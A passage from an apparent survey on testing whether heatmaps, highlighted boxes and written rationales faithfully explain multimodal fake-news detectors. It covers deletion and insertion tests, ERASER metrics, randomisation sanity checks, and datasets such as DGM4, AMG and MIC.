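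$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p_{\text{fake}}(t, v_{-q})\,dq, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p_{\text{fake}}(t, v_{+q})\,dq$$

A good map has a small deletion area, because the probability falls quickly, and a large insertion area, because it recovers quickly. With invented figures, a deletion test might look like this:

| Share of patches removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
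| In the heatmap's order | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| In random order | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.39 for the heatmap order and 0.58 for the random order. Both curves start with the whole photograph and end with none of it, so the difference comes only from the order of removal.

The random order is essential when the detector also has a caption. If the detector ignores the photograph and outputs 0.92 however much of it is shown, every heatmap has an insertion area of 0.92. That looks excellent, but the score comes entirely from the caption.

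A common variant also runs the test in the opposite order, removing the least important patches first, and the probability should then stay high. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) uses both orders on photographs of birds. Chefer and colleagues had earlier used both orders for their relevance maps.

Deletion and insertion can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an image very unlike it. Insertion also favours maps that spread importance widely, since these restore useful secondary details sooner, while deletion favours sharper maps. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports results after changing 10%, 20% and 30% of the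 image, before the effects of large masks dominate.

*GLIMPSE* (2025) ran the deletion and insertion tests on attention maps from a large vision-language model. Over the first 30% of patches, raw attention had a deletion score of 0.723 and attention rollout had 0.901, where lower is better. Rollout also did worse on insertion. In Abnar and Zuidema's small verb network, rollout was a much better guide to importance than raw attention, so a method's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

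Researchers can extend the tests to text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) runs one version that hides only parts of the image and another that hides parts of the image and the question together. It blurs the chosen image regions and replaces words with padding tokens. *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead scores its image maps on object recognition and its text maps on matching captions to pictures. Good results on both tests would not show whether the maps find a word and an image patch that matter only together.

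### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets with two measures of faithfulness. If $x$ is the input, $r$ the part that the explanation marks as important, and $p$ the probability of the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Suppose a detector gives a post a score of 0.92, the post without the marked words 0.35, and the marked words alone 0.88. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the marked words are removed, here 0.57, so the score depended heavily on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words are kept, here 0.04, so they were nearly enough to produce the original score. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are therefore good.

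Both measures depend on how much of the text the explanation marks. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues therefore average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and compare the result with what random scores give. Two of their datasets involve comparing one text with another, the closest they come to comparing a caption with a photograph. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against source texts. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

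| Method | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, attention was practically no better than random scores. LIME did best on both datasets, but the test gives it some advantage because LIME also works by deleting words and observing how the output changes.

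The benchmark also includes words that people marked as evidence. On film reviews, attention matched these words better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Choosing between the two by how sensible their highlights looked would therefore have favoured the less faithful method.

### A sensible heatmap that explains almost nothing

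Suppose a detector gives the flood post a 0.92 probability of being fake, and the heatmap highlights the shop sign and the water around it. A moderator would find this convincing. Now we change the post in four ways and run the detector again. The figures are invented:

| Change to the post | P(fake) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | |
| Remove the 20% of patches the heatmap ranks highest | 0.91 | 0.01 |
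| Remove a random 20% of patches | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Replace the photograph with an unrelated one | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Delete two words from the caption | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The highlighted patches mattered no more to this verdict than randomly chosen patches did. The image heatmap therefore explains almost nothing about the verdict, and far less than the two words do.

The squashing function flattens changes in probabilities near 1, which can hide real effects, so it helps to convert back to the detector's raw scores. The original post has a score of 2.44. Removing the top patches lowers it by 0.13, removing random patches by 0.25, and swapping in the unrelated photograph by 0.35, while deleting the words lowers it by 3.06. The raw scores therefore support the same conclusion. In practice we would also repeat the random removal many times, since a single draw might include an important patch by chance.

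The detector may still have used the photograph. If the two deleted words named the city, a detector that compares the place in the caption with the place in the photograph would give the same results. Without the name it has nothing to compare, so the score falls. With an unrelated photograph the place is still wrong, so the score stays high. The heatmap would be just as useless, but because it missed the patches that the detector compared with the caption. To tell whether the detector ignored the photograph or compared it with the caption, we need to test it with a photograph that matches the caption.

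### Changing one input or one detail

When a post has both a photograph and a caption, we can replace one and keep the other, which isn't possible with a photograph alone. Each replacement should come in two versions, one that matches the input we kept and one that doesn't, because a detector that compares the two inputs will respond differently to the two versions.

A more precise test alters only the detail that creates the mismatch. In the flood post, that means repainting the shop sign in the language of the city in the caption, or changing the city's name to the one where somebody took the photograph. The next table gives invented results for one detector that reads only the caption and another that compares places:

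| Caption | Shop sign | Reads only the caption | Compares places |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | City B (the original post) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| City A | City A | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| City B | City B | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| City B | City A | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Changing only the sign distinguishes the detectors, whereas changing only the caption lowers both scores. Changing both the caption and the sign provides a check. If the detector compares places, the second edit should bring back the "fake" verdict that the first one removed.

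The test also needs control edits of about the same size, such as repainting a parked car or changing the name of a month. Otherwise a drop might come from the editing itself. Hasić and colleagues made a similar comparison on chest X-rays, using one of the shortcuts they had planted. Removing the hospital's mark changed the verdict from "abnormal" to "normal", while editing only the report did not change it.

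If only the photograph's date is wrong, there may be no visible detail to change.

### Hidden patches are unlike the training data

Hidden patches, like missing photographs, have no neutral substitute. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may identify an oval region as a balloon if they restore it on a plain background, so they use a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they prefer a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

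Kibria and Lafond instead fill patches with the median colour of their training images, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. Averaging makes the results depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide that a map does well with one fill and badly with another.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show how much a heatmap test can depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. They deleted, blurred or averaged out random pixels in ordinary photographs and found examples where the classifier changed its answer although most of the content was still visible. In such cases, a changed verdict doesn't show that the hidden pixels were important. In many of their comparisons, tests using the usual fills barely separated real heatmaps from random ones.

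Their alternative uses an image generator to repaint the most important patches. If the classifier's top answer is "cat" and its second is "dog", the generator fills those patches with something that fits "dog". The heatmap gets credit only if the answer changes to "dog". It gets more credit if a new heatmap for "dog" highlights the repainted area or places that already supported that answer. The researchers repeat this with 10% to 50% of the image repainted, because above 50% the generator tends to add another object.

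The new test separated real maps from random ones more clearly and changed the ranking of methods. With the older fills, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, came first for convolutional networks. With repainting, Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, did better. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from the artificial look of the altered images.

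They also report that their rankings agree better with people's preferences. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this agreement is evidence that the preferred maps are plausible but doesn't show whether they are faithful. The better argument for the test is that its altered images look more like real ones.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared fills on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They tried three fixed intensities, as well as attention masking, which stops the network from attending to the chosen patches at all. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

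| Method | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a Grad-CAM variant) | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method was only 0.009 better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods were 0.176 better than random. The value used for black was far outside the range of any test scan, and Poolpol and colleagues think that it disrupted the network no matter which patches they covered.

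They stress that the ranking of methods changes with the fill. This part of the result is weak, because the differences between the top two methods are well within the margin of error. It is much clearer that the methods lose their contrast with random maps when the fill is black, so a researcher who had tried only black patches could have concluded that none of them worked.

In the same study, comparing Grad-CAM with plain attention rollout is also unfair because only Grad-CAM explains a chosen class. Grad-CAM appears far better than rollout, which scored 0.413 with attention masking. But averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its score to 0.475, so its advantage came largely from targeting a specific class.

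Neither study concerns news. Cohen and colleagues used photographs of objects and animals, and Poolpol and colleagues used 116 test scans and a classifier that was right 57% of the time. The problem with fills should carry over to fake-news detectors, because it arises from giving a network inputs unlike its training data. Repainting may carry over less well, because a generator can paint a dog into a photograph, but "real" is not an object it can paint into a fake post. A detector that has learned to spot AI-generated pictures might also respond to traces of the generator, so the repainting itself could raise its "fake" score.

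Attention masking hides parts of a photograph without painting over them, but it works only for transformers, and a detector that has never processed an incomplete photograph may still behave oddly.

Fills are a problem for text as well. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by rigging a model's faithfulness score. They trained a second network to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the words marked by an explanation, or lacked those words. They passed on the original model's output for complete texts and substituted whatever probabilities would give a good score for incomplete ones.

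On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. The model's F1 score stayed at 92.4, and its explanations of complete reviews did not change. The score for random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME had scored without the manipulation. A detector that wasn't built to inflate these scores could still easily treat a post with missing words differently for reasons unrelated to the words' importance.

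One remedy is to remove the parts the heatmap marks as important from the training data, retrain, and measure the loss in accuracy. Hsia and colleagues object that this tests a new model instead of the one being explained. They also describe a proposal to include randomly masked examples in the original training. This seems more promising for fake-news detection, because developers could deploy the same detector they test, and its training would already have included posts with hidden patches or words. But Hsia and colleagues doubt that fixing the data mismatch is enough to make the scores measure what we want.

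### Randomising the detector's weights

Another approach leaves the post alone and damages the detector. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reason that a heatmap can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same after the network has lost that knowledge. They replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and draw a new heatmap each time. If $E_\theta(x)$ is the map for image $x$ from the trained network and $E_{\theta'}(x)$ is the map after randomisation, they calculate

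$$s = \text{similarity}\big(E_\theta(x), E_{\theta'}(x)\big),$$

using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. A method passes if $s$ falls clearly as the damage spreads.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, and so did the sharpened form of Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The sharpened map's attractive fine detail therefore reveals little about what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the maps from failing methods resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training.

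With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation that takes signs into account fell to zero. A heatmap that showed only the magnitude of each attribution would hide this change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation close to zero after randomising only the last layer.

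Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images. Maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A fake-news detector could be tested the same way by shuffling "real" and "fake" among the training posts, retraining it and comparing the maps. If the retrained detector's maps still highlighted faces and signs, those highlights would not show that the original detector had learned anything about fake posts.

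Later work showed that a method can fail the check because of the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the original test images usually contained one central object. An untrained network may respond to that object too, because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld combined two pictures in each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one, so it passed the check. They conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. News photographs usually contain many people and objects, so the single-object problem should affect them less.

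In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections. The more damaging one is that pure noise passes the check. Two unrelated random maps have almost no similarity, which counts as the best possible result, so the check favours methods that produce noisy maps. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation check but clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed.

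They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever weights the upper layers have, so it should stay dark in the map. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomisation may change even the class scores surprisingly little.

This applies directly to detectors with frozen encoders, such as the one by Miao and colleagues. We could randomise only the fusion component and the classifier, where any comparison of image and text must take place. If the map didn't change at all, that would be a bad sign, since it would reflect only the encoders. Binder and colleagues expect a faithful method's map to change partly. Passing the check is a minimum requirement, and the size of the change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

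### How often researchers run these tests

Published work on multimodal explanation rarely includes such tests. Kibria and colleagues systematically reviewed 55 studies of attention-based models from January 2020 to January 2024. The studies cover many kinds of input, from medical scans to program code, and include models that process several versions of a single input. Attention-based explanations were the most common, appearing in 34.6% of the papers that used an explanation method.

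The review counts 81 evaluations of explanations. Of these, 47 were qualitative, which often meant researchers looked at a few examples and judged whether they made sense. Only 3 were quantitative studies with people, 26 used objective measures, and 5 didn't fit the classification.

The review classes 18 of the 26 objective evaluations as tests of faithfulness, but it uses the term broadly. Half of these studies used scores such as BLEU, which count the words or phrases a generated text shares with a reference text. These scores measure agreement with a human explanation, so they test what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The review identifies only two studies, by Chefer and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that masked the most and least important parts of each modality in turn. None of the 55 studies reviewed used randomisation, and none of the objective measures captured how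 well an explanation reflects the interaction between modalities.

The field has grown since January 2024, and several papers in this section ran such tests on newer vision-language models. The review is not specific to fake news, but its findings match the fake-news systems with attention maps and LIME highlights, whose developers mostly showed only a few examples.

### What a faithful map leaves out

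A heatmap that passes every test so far identifies the parts of the post that the output is sensitive to, but it doesn't show what the detector computed from them.

Consider a post that reads "Scenes from tonight's #LyonRiot", with a photograph of a crowd packed in front of the town hall in Lille. One detector compares the place in the caption with the place in the photograph. Another looks for a crowd together with the word "riot" and has no notion of place. For both, the heatmap highlights the hashtag and the middle of the photograph, where the crowd and the town hall share the same patches. With invented figures, the two detectors might respond as follows:

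| Version of the post | Compares places | Crowd plus "riot" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hashtag hidden | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Middle of the photograph hidden | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both hidden | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hashtag changed to #LilleRiot | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Hashtag changed to #LyonMarathon | 0.92 | 0.15 |

Hiding parts of the post can't tell the two detectors apart, because the first four rows are identical. Even Wang and Wang's interaction score, which distinguished a comparison from a simple sum, is 0.92 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.77 for both. The score correctly shows that the hashtag and the photograph matter together, but not how they are related.

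Changing the city in the hashtag distinguishes the two detectors. With "#LilleRiot", the caption matches the photograph, so the detector that compares places lowers its score. The other detector doesn't, because the crowd and the word "Riot" are still there. The marathon version confirms this with the opposite result.

The detector that compares places could catch other photographs with the wrong location, while the other would flag accurate reports of real riots and miss the flood post. A moderator who saw the heatmap and recognised the town hall would probably assume that either detector had identified the city as wrong.

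A finer heatmap might separate the town hall from the crowd in this example, but the same ambiguity can arise within a single object. If a map highlights only a shop sign, the detector may have responded to the sign's language, to a shop that often appears in fake posts, or to blurred lettering. To find out which, we would have to translate the sign, replace it with one from a different shop, and sharpen the lettering, one change at a time.

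These experiments show how a detector behaves, which is often what a moderator needs to know, but different computations can produce the same behaviour. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can predict their own answers when an input is missing or added, and explicitly makes no claim about what happens inside them. Each edit rules out only the explanations that somebody thought to test. For example, a detector that had memorised that Lille's town hall appears in fake posts about Lyon would respond to both hashtag changes as if it were comparing places. Only posts about other cities would reveal the difference.

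## Explanations the model is trained to give: marked regions and written reasons

Researchers can train a detector to output an explanation along with its verdict, instead of computing one afterwards. The detector might draw a box around an altered face, pick a reason from a list or write a paragraph. If the dataset includes the correct box or reason, researchers can score the explanation as they score the verdict. A high score shows that the explanation is right about the post, but not that the detector reached its verdict for that reason, because a detector can learn to give the right verdict and the right reason separately.

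### Boxes around altered faces

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, built the dataset DGM4 from news photographs of people and their captions. It has 230,000 image-text pairs. They left 77,426 of these unchanged and used software to alter the rest in one or more of four ways:

| Alteration | What the software did | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Replaced the largest face with another person's | 66,722 |
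| Face attribute | Gave the main person the opposite emotion | 56,411 |
| Text swap | Substituted a different caption naming the same person | 43,546 |
| Text attribute | Reversed the sentiment of emotional words | 18,588 |

Because software made the edits, the dataset can record where each one is, as a box around the face or a label on each altered word. The researchers then trained a detector, HAMMER, with four output networks. One gives the verdict, one the type of alteration, one the corners of a box, and one a label for each word. Training minimises the sum of five losses:

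$$L = L_{\text{verdict}} + L_{\text{type}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The last is a contrastive loss like CLIP's, except that it also pushes apart the embeddings of altered pairs.

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 67%. HAMMER's boxes had an average IoU of 76.5%. The model found 68.0% of the altered words, and 75.0% of the words it marked were altered. Its verdicts were 86.4% accurate.

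Researchers still use these measures. *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (2026), for example, scores its boxes by average IoU. *Bridging Pixels and Words* (2026) reports better verdicts and locations than HAMMER++, the improved version that Shao, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond* (2023). *Bridging Pixels and Words* also reports that HAMMER++ often marks the wrong place even when it classifies the post correctly.

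Verdict and box can come apart like this because HAMMER's verdict network doesn't use the box. Shao and colleagues retrained the detector without some of the losses:

| Losses used in training | Verdict accuracy | Average IoU of boxes | F1 for altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 86.4% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| All except the box loss | 86.3% | 4.7% | 71.3% |
| All except the word loss | 86.2% | 76.5% | 22.5% |
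| Verdict loss only | 83.8% | 4.8% | 26.5% |

When the model is trained without the box loss, its boxes are useless, but its verdicts are almost as accurate. The extra losses together improve the verdicts slightly. But the model clearly doesn't need a good box to reach a good verdict, so the box's accuracy can't show what the verdict depended on. DGM4 has an original for every altered photograph, so one could test this directly by putting the original face back and seeing whether the "fake" score drops.

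The boxes also don't seem to come from comparing the photograph with the caption. Shao and colleagues designed the box network to look for patches that conflict with the text. But when they tested on image alterations alone, a version of HAMMER without any text did almost as well as the full version, with an average IoU of 75.6% against 75.7%. A detector that recognised an altered photograph could find most swapped faces just by outlining the largest face. HAMMER does, however, use the photograph to find altered words, since adding it raised the F1 for those words from 37.8% to 72.1%.

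### Labels for why a post is fake

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Each Fake News is Fake in its Own Way*, took a different approach and labelled the reason a post is fake. Their dataset, AMG, has 5,022 posts from Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, of which 2,004 are fake. Three annotators considered each fake post, using the fact-checkers' article about it, and a majority vote decided between five reasons:

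- The image is fabricated (434 posts).
- The image is only text and proves nothing (295).
- The image and text are about different people, places or organisations (133).
- These match, but the text misrepresents the event in the image (667).
- The image is genuine but older than the text implies (475).

The flood post belongs in the last group. The researchers' own detector, MGCA, might catch it because MGCA uses a reverse image search to find the photograph's earliest date, then subtracts that date from the date of the text. Without this comparison, MGCA's verdict accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.9%.

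MGCA gave the right reason for 73.9% of posts, which is less often than it gave the right verdict. This figure counts "real" as a sixth answer, and 60% of the posts are real, so a detector that always answered "real" would score about 60%. MGCA's F1 score for reasons was 56.7%.

MGCA correctly labelled as fake a post claiming that Iran had fired missiles at terrorists in Pakistan in 2018, but it gave the wrong reason. The photograph was from 2015, yet MGCA cited mismatched entities instead of the date. Guo and colleagues suspect this was because it found no terrorists in the picture. A moderator who followed that explanation would examine the people in the photograph and might never check its date. Even a correct reason may not be what decided the verdict, because the verdict and the reason come from separate final networks that share the same clues.

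### A real picture can carry a false claim

DGM4 labels a pair fake if it has been edited in any way. Outside the dataset, a false claim can appear with a genuine photograph, or a true claim with an edited one. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing whether an image is manipulated helps to detect fake news. They used the outputs of five deepfake detectors, which look for traces of manipulation in the pixels, as verdicts on whole posts. The best F1 score was 0.53 on MMFakeBench and 0.49 on DGM4.

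They also built a fact-checking system in which a language model searches for evidence, two further models argue about it and another decides. Then they added a deepfake detector's output to the evidence:

| | MMFakeBench, F1 | DGM4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking system | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Same system with a deepfake detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The extra information made the verdicts worse. Most fakes in MMFakeBench involve false text or a mismatch between image and text, so a detector that correctly reports that the image is unmanipulated pushes the system towards "real". Even on DGM4, where many images are manipulated, the detectors missed subtle edits. In one case, a deepfake detector confidently classified a swapped face as real. The system then stopped examining the image early, found sources that supported the caption, and labelled the post real.

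These detectors don't draw boxes, but even a perfect box would have the same limitation, because it shows where the pixels changed and not whether the claim is true. A box is still a good explanation when the edit itself is the deception. On DGM4, HAMMER's accuracy is 86.4%, far above the fact-checking system's 55%, though the two figures come from different parts of the dataset. HAMMER had trained on the kind of edit DGM4 contains, and a web search probably seldom reveals that somebody changed a face.

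### Written reasons

A rationale, a written justification of a model's verdict, can cover more kinds of deception. SNIFFER, a large vision-language model from 2024, explains out-of-context images. It takes a picture and caption and can also use text from the web. Its developers trained it partly on explanations written by GPT-4. TRUST-VL, from 2025, also covers false text and altered images. Its developers trained it on 198,000 examples of step-by-step fact-checking.

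*Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents MMRGV, a system that uses rationales as input to a second detector. Qwen2-VL-72B writes three rationales per post, covering the text, the image and whether the two are consistent. Each includes a judgement of "real", "fake" or "undetermined". Smaller networks then estimate how reliable each rationale is, use a gate to scale it up or down, and combine all three with the original text to reach a verdict.

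During training for the step the researchers call verification, a rationale counts as correct if its judgement matches the post's label. The networks don't check whether its statements are true, so a rationale that describes a nonexistent watermark in a fake post would still count as correct if its judgement was "fake".

On Weibo, MMRGV reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for Qwen2-VL alone and 91.8% for a text classifier. Removing any one of the three rationales lowered macro-F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues also found that the final verdict was right in more than 90% of the cases where a rationale's judgement was wrong. This is good for accuracy but awkward for explanation, because in many of those cases a moderator would see the verdict "fake" beside a rationale arguing that the post is real. Hiding the rationales that disagree would make the explanation look better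 without improving it.

### MIC: training on the verdict and the reason together

Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, train one model to give both marked regions and written reasons. They started with 4,406 captioned news photographs from the New York Times and used an image generator to change one detail in each. Pairing each caption with both the original and the edited photograph makes 8,812 image-claim pairs. In one edited photograph, the generator added a poster for the 2014 World Cup in Brazil to a street scene captioned "Broadway, New York City, 1951".

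The changes fall into nine types: clothing, flags, gestures, signs, architecture, infrastructure, technology, branding and environment. GPT-5.5 drafted a description of each change and an explanation of why it contradicts the caption. For the test set, two people checked every example and kept only those they both approved.

Given a picture and a claim, the model writes out its reasoning, a verdict, the type of inconsistency, a description of the detail and an explanation. Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, Qwen3-VL-4B, a fairly small vision-language model, learns to reproduce the reference answers. In the reinforcement stage, it writes eight answers to each example, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For an inconsistent pair, the score is

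$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{type}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{description}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{explanation}}.$$

Each of the first three terms is 1 if the answer gets that part right and 0 if it doesn't. The last two are cosine similarities between the embeddings of the model's text and the reference text. An answer about the World Cup poster with the right format, verdict and type, and similarities of 0.8, would score 0.94. Another with the right verdict but the wrong type, and similarities of 0.4, would score 0.57, so training favours the first. No term measures whether the explanation had anything to do with the verdict.

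The test set has two halves. In one, the inserted details also appear in the training data, and in the other they are new:

| | MIC, familiar details | MIC, new details | Best other model, familiar details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 for verdicts | 94.9% | 90.3% | 64.0% |
| Correct type of inconsistency | 89.8% | 78.7% | 40.4% |
| Similarity of description | 83.0% | 72.1% | 43.4% |
| Similarity of explanation | 82.5% | 75.8% | 46.2% |

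The other models were not trained on this dataset, so practice with the task and with the style of the references accounts for much of the difference. Reinforcement learning added 4.7 points of macro-F1 on familiar details and 4.1 on new ones, and most of the remaining gain came from supervised training. SNIFFER scored only 46.7% for verdicts and 10.7% for explanations on the familiar half. Zeng and colleagues point out that it assumes a genuine image with a misleading caption, the reverse of their setting.

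### Computing the verdict from named questions

Another way to tie an explanation to a verdict is to make it part of the calculation. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, do this in a system called PCGR. GPT-5 studies posts that the detector got wrong and proposes questions, or concepts, such as "Does the text exaggerate the event?". A filter drops any question that is too similar to an existing one, or whose answer is almost always yes or almost always no. The detector gives each remaining question a probability and combines the probabilities layer by layer:

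$$\hat p_i = \lambda p_i \cdot (1-\lambda)\prod_j \alpha_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, the product covers the higher-layer questions linked to question $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight and $\lambda$ is a mixing parameter. The bottom node's result is the verdict.

In one fake post, the text mentions a video but the image is a photograph. The concept "right context" gets a probability of 0.08, which contributes 0.08 × 0.93 ≈ 0.07 to the next concept. The final score is 0.21, so PCGR classifies the post as fake. However, the printed formula can't produce a score above 0.25 if $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so a plus sign between its two parts may have been intended.

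PCGR classified 80.6% of MMFakeBench posts correctly, 6.5 points more than MGCA. On AMG, Yang and colleagues report 84.3% for PCGR and 78.2% for MGCA. But Guo and colleagues had reported 83.2% for MGCA on their own split of AMG, so PCGR's real advantage there may be small.

The verdict in this design depends on the listed probabilities, which answers one objection to written rationales. Someone could change "right context" from 0.08 to 0.9, recompute the verdict and see how much it changes.

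The concepts' names are less certain to describe what PCGR measures. PCGR can learn types of manipulation from a dataset's labels, where these exist, but it learns to answer the generated questions only through the verdict. Each probability comes from embeddings of the whole text and image, so "right context" could measure sensational wording or traces of image editing if these help predict the verdict. Yang and colleagues score the verdicts and the types of manipulation, but not the answers to the generated questions. Comparing PCGR's answers with people's answers for a sample of posts would show whether the names fit.

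### What similarity to a reference measures

In MIC's dataset, the reference explanation describes what the image generator changed, and it stays the same whichever detector researchers test. Therefore, as with BLEU scores, a close match to the reference can't show that an explanation is faithful to the detector.

Suppose two detectors both label the Broadway picture inconsistent. The first compares the poster's date with the caption's. The second detects traces of the image generator, labels the picture inconsistent for that reason, and then describes whatever object looks most out of place. Both generate the explanation that a 2014 poster can't appear in 1951, and both get the same similarity score. If the second had generated "this image contains traces of AI editing", its explanation would have been faithful but scored worse.

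The second detector is a realistic possibility because every inconsistent picture in the main dataset is AI-edited and every consistent one is an original photograph, so a model could do well by recognising AI editing. Zeng and colleagues tested for this by pairing each of 200 claims with two AI-generated pictures, one with an inconsistency and one with only a harmless addition, such as a traffic cone in a subway yard. MIC's macro-F1 was 84.9%, so it can't be relying only on whether a picture looks AI-generated. The score is about 10 points lower than on the familiar half of the main test, and part of that gap may come from the unfamiliar image generator.

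Similarity is also a rough measure of whether an explanation is right, because an explanation can share most of its wording with the reference and still be wrong on the decisive point. In nine of the 30 MIC failures that Zeng and colleagues examined, the model named the wrong country or brand. They also used the same embedding model for training and scoring, which could favour MIC. With another embedding model, the similarity of MIC's descriptions fell from 83.0% to 69.7%, though MIC remained far ahead of the two models they compared it with.

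The order of the output matters too, because each token can depend only on earlier ones. MIC writes its reasoning before the verdict and its description and explanation after it, so only the reasoning can influence the verdict.

*Evidence-Grounded Forensic Reasoning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a DGM4 detector to output its verdict, box and altered words before writing a rationale that describes the evidence. Training rewards the detector when the rationale cites the same places as the answer. This prevents the rationale from discussing a hand when the box is around a face, but it only makes the outputs agree with one another. The model that wrote the training rationales already knew the correct answers, so the detector learned from examples of justifying a known verdict.

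A reason written after the verdict can still be accurate, because the same internal signal may produce both, just as a person can correctly explain a decision they have just made. But checking whether it is accurate requires a test that changes the input.

### Changing the detail that the rationale mentions

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) warn that convincing explanations may not reflect what drove a model's answer, and they propose a way to test this. They ask a vision-language model a question about an image and have it explain its answer. They then use an image generator to change the visual details mentioned in the explanation, and ask again. A language model helps judge whether the answer and the explanation changed as they should. On 120 examples from a visual question-answering dataset, they found substantial gaps between the details that models cited and those that affected their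 answers.

The same test would work on a fake-news rationale. Suppose a model calls the flood post fake because a shop sign is in the wrong language for the city. We repaint the sign in the right language and run the model again:

| New verdict | New rationale | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Real | No longer objects to the sign | The sign mattered, and the rationale reflected this |
| Fake | Gives another reason | The sign wasn't needed for the verdict |
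| Fake | Still objects to the sign | The model didn't read the sign properly |
| Real | Still objects to the sign | The rationale and the verdict come from different cues |

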